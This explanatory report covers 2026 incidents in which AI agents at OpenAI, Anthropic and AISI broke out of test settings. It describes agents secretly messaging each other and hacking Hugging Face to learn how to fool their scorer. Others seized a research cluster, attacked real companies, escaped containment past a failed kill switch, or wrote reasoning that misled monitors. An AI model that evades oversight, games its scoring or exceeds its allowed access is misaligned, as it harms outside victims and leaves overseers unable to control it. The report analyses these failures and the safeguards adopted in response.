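In May and June 2026 OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. It ran many copies of them as agents on separate tasks, and most were supposed to work alone and offline. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), some agents found ways to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet. One internal team noticed this in late May. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, but the leaders who dealt with it did not know how significant the messages were. The security team closed the routes it knew about, and OpenAI resumed testing.

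The next test was a set of 898 hacking exercises called ExploitGym. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, and some may be impossible. Agents stuck on these exercises got back in touch with one another. On 11 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems and obtained passwords and a limited amount of private data. They later gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

OpenAI's security alarm went off on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly reported the intrusion. Forlini (2026) adds in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not yet know that its own models had carried out the attack.

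Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents could already produce the required answers without solving the exercises, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had got the answers. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it, not to steal answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

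Some agents described the attack as unethical and refused to take part. METR based its conclusion about motive on what the agents wrote as they worked, and it had to use other AI agents, which it called "often-unreliable", to read most of that writing.

### Was OpenAI in a hurry?

OpenAI said the incident happened because training had rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating, the tests lacked the safeguards that protect its public products, the agents found unknown software flaws, and staff did not pass on early warnings effectively. When the company later repeated the exercises with ChatGPT's usual instructions and controls, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100.

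OpenAI also calculated that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too favourable, because the company had improved the system using lessons from the incident. Even before July, however, it had monitored many training runs and most internal coding by agents but not the hacking tests, so more care would probably have prevented the harm.

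There is much less evidence that pressure explains the lack of care. OpenAI's account mentions no deadline or competitor. The nearest thing to haste is the decision to resume testing within days of the outage, before anyone understood what the agents were doing. But the people who handled the outage did not know the significance of what colleagues had seen in May, so poor communication would explain the decision equally well.

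METR could not settle the question. OpenAI set the scope of the investigation, which excluded the earlier incidents in training and the company's own response. METR also wrote that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its drafting and editing choices, though it stood by its conclusions. The absence of any mention of deadlines is therefore only weak evidence that there were none.

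### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. In September Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents, all in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The usual safeguards were also off.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and it used a password from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. An unreleased research model stopped once it concluded it was attacking real systems. That may have been luck, because the model usually continued when Anthropic reran parts of the exercise.

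In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September, it thought the models had also been reckless and had explained away evidence that the internet was real. It said it had overstated the earlier claim, partly because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. Few people, though, would have wanted the company to wait until September to say anything.

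Anthropic's investigators found no single root cause in training. The best evidence of haste is in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which describes problems with training environments (the tasks and scoring rules from which a model learns by trial and error). By spring 2026 the company was producing these environments faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to them for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them.

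To see what such faults could do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that rewarded cheating or could be made to reward it. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked outside systems, while Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. Anthropic therefore suspects that faults it had missed contributed to the real incidents.

This evidence connects a fast pace of work to dangerous behaviour, but two links are uncertain. Anthropic found that biased reasoning did not become more common as training went on, so the environments may not have taught it directly. The company also did not say why it was producing environments so quickly. Competition is a plausible reason, but so is the fact that more environments make a better model. Anthropic also thinks the incidents would not have happened if the partner's tests had been offline as intended.

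### Nineteen actions in a government test

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that sells no products, had a similar problem. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems on 28 July 2026, during a test of models' hacking abilities. AISI had given the models open internet access and disabled some safety filters to find out what they could do.

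AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, according to eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) mentions attempts to create fake online identities and to add malicious code to a public software project. AISI said none of the attempts caused real-world harm. The totals do not show that Mythos 5 is more dangerous than GPT-5.6 Sol, because the comparison depends on how many runs each model had.

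| Incident | Who ran the tests | Main causes identified | Evidence of haste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | OpenAI | Cheating learned in training, missing safeguards, poor handling of warnings | Tests resumed before staff understood the warnings |
| Anthropic's four incidents | Anthropic, in a partner's test environments | Internet access left open by mistake, recklessness, biased reasoning | Training environments produced faster than staff could check them |
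| AISI's 19 actions | AISI | Open internet access and disabled filters, both deliberate | None reported |

The Decoder reports that METR has recorded dozens more incidents across the major AI companies and wants independent researchers to investigate the most serious ones or review the companies' findings. METR mainly wants to know what "motives" led the models to misbehave and how training and deployment produced those motives. The answers could help prevent a repeat, but an investigator of commercial pressure would also have to ask about managers' motives, and about who set the test schedule and who decided to run without monitoring.

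### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It cited the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that its Astra model might be critically dangerous at hacking. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold after the two weeks.

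OpenAI then required monitoring of all training and testing in which tools were available to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Fortune (2026) reports that the system should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. If staff cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the work. OpenAI also isolated its test machines more strictly and began training its models to stop when a task is impossible.

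These measures did not prevent another escape on 20 September, when an internal research model got out of a restricted training environment and gained limited internet access. The company's "kill switch" failed, according to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November.

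Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, reported that in October the company banned live internet access during the training of its most advanced models. OpenAI also built a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A model now has to pass one review before staff can use it and another before release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced training run. It concedes that such documents cannot yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

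The pauses show that a leading developer can stop some of its most valuable work even when rivals are close behind. OpenAI says the work caused "great cost and delays", and the August rules take computing capacity away from research every day.

But the two pauses lasted only about 25 days in total, and OpenAI kept selling its existing models. It also had selfish reasons to stop, since the agents had taken over part of its own research network. Its main competitor, Anthropic, was slowing down too. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks after its own incidents, and earlier in the year it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. OpenAI therefore probably fell behind less than it would have if it had stopped alone. Neither pause shows what OpenAI would do if a safety problem took a year to solve and a rival kept going.

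### Release, keep or do not train

Mills, citing more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, reported that by November OpenAI and Anthropic had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. Staff were debating whether to release such models, keep future ones for internal use, or stop training new ones. They disagreed about whether the safety problems could be solved.

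Commercial pressure pushes companies most directly towards releasing their models, and the Pentagon wants to use new models soon after release. Strangers can misuse a released model and harm the public, but users and outside researchers can also find its faults and publish them.

A company that keeps a model inside gives up these sales, but it can still use the model to write code, do research and build the next model. In August 2026 Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company was using it heavily for coding, work as an agent and generating data. Anthropic had no plans to release it and said that training such exploratory models was standard practice. By May, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models*, Claude was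 already writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its own software.

In a race, using a model for internal research may be worth more than selling access to it. If the model lets a company do 18 months of research in 12, the company gains six months on its rivals that year. Rivals who suspect this will want to do the same. Mills reports that some people also think a company could recover part of the lost revenue by selling products for business, science and mathematics while keeping its strongest models inside the company.

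Keeping a model inside the company would not end military pressure either. The Pentagon's 30-day clock starts only when a model is released to the public, but a defence ministry that learned of an unreleased model could still ask for access. It might even prefer a model that foreign rivals could not study. Soldiers could then depend on a system that no independent tester had seen.

Not training the model is the only choice that leaves nothing to steal or contain, but it is also the choice that commercial and military pressure most strongly discourage. The company would have neither sales nor faster research to justify the cost of its computing contracts, and a government that fears falling behind China would have reason to object. A company that pauses can still make either of the other two choices later, when it has better safeguards, but it cannot make its rivals wait.

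### Where the companies stand

OpenAI told Mills it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, praised a proposal by the company's chief scientist for industry-wide limits on AI development.

Anthropic says its responsibility begins in training and includes its own use of models. It told Mills it might hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage, and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. In August it called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing as soon as possible". Neither company has said it will stop training until the problem is solved, even if others continue.

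Employees with direct knowledge of the unreleased models were less confident. Several told Mills that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. These employees spoke anonymously, so their claim is hard to check, but that summer's incidents show that managers can be unaware of warnings their own staff have seen.

### What outsiders cannot see

Internal use has safety advantages, especially in tracing faults and withdrawing the system, two of the four conditions for learning safely from use. The users are employees, so a developer can trace a problem to a person or a task and switch the model off. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that OpenAI now monitors all internal use in which a model has tools.

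Faults are harder to notice when a model is kept inside the company, as incidents in 2026 showed. Hugging Face announced the July break-in before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. One of Anthropic's four incidents took place in January, and the company did not find it until August. It then searched about 481 million records for similar cases, which no outsider could have done, and found no others as serious. If a model damages only its developer's systems, or a victim never notices an attack, the public may learn of the incident only if the developer looks for it and discloses it.

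Monitoring also becomes less reliable when a model's written reasoning is misleading. Anthropic tested a new monitor on the records of its incidents and found that it would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. A separate system that blocks actions as they happen reliably caught this behaviour. Mills's sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a deceptive version. The models a company is most likely to keep internal may therefore be the hardest to monitor.

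Independent evaluators working inside a company could restore some of the missing scrutiny. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot that the company began in November with four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research. Altman had said that outside researchers would get "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found that the pilot appeared much more restrictive. Evaluators who can read a model's records but cannot ask managers about schedules may learn why the model misbehaved, but not why the company was running it unmonitored.
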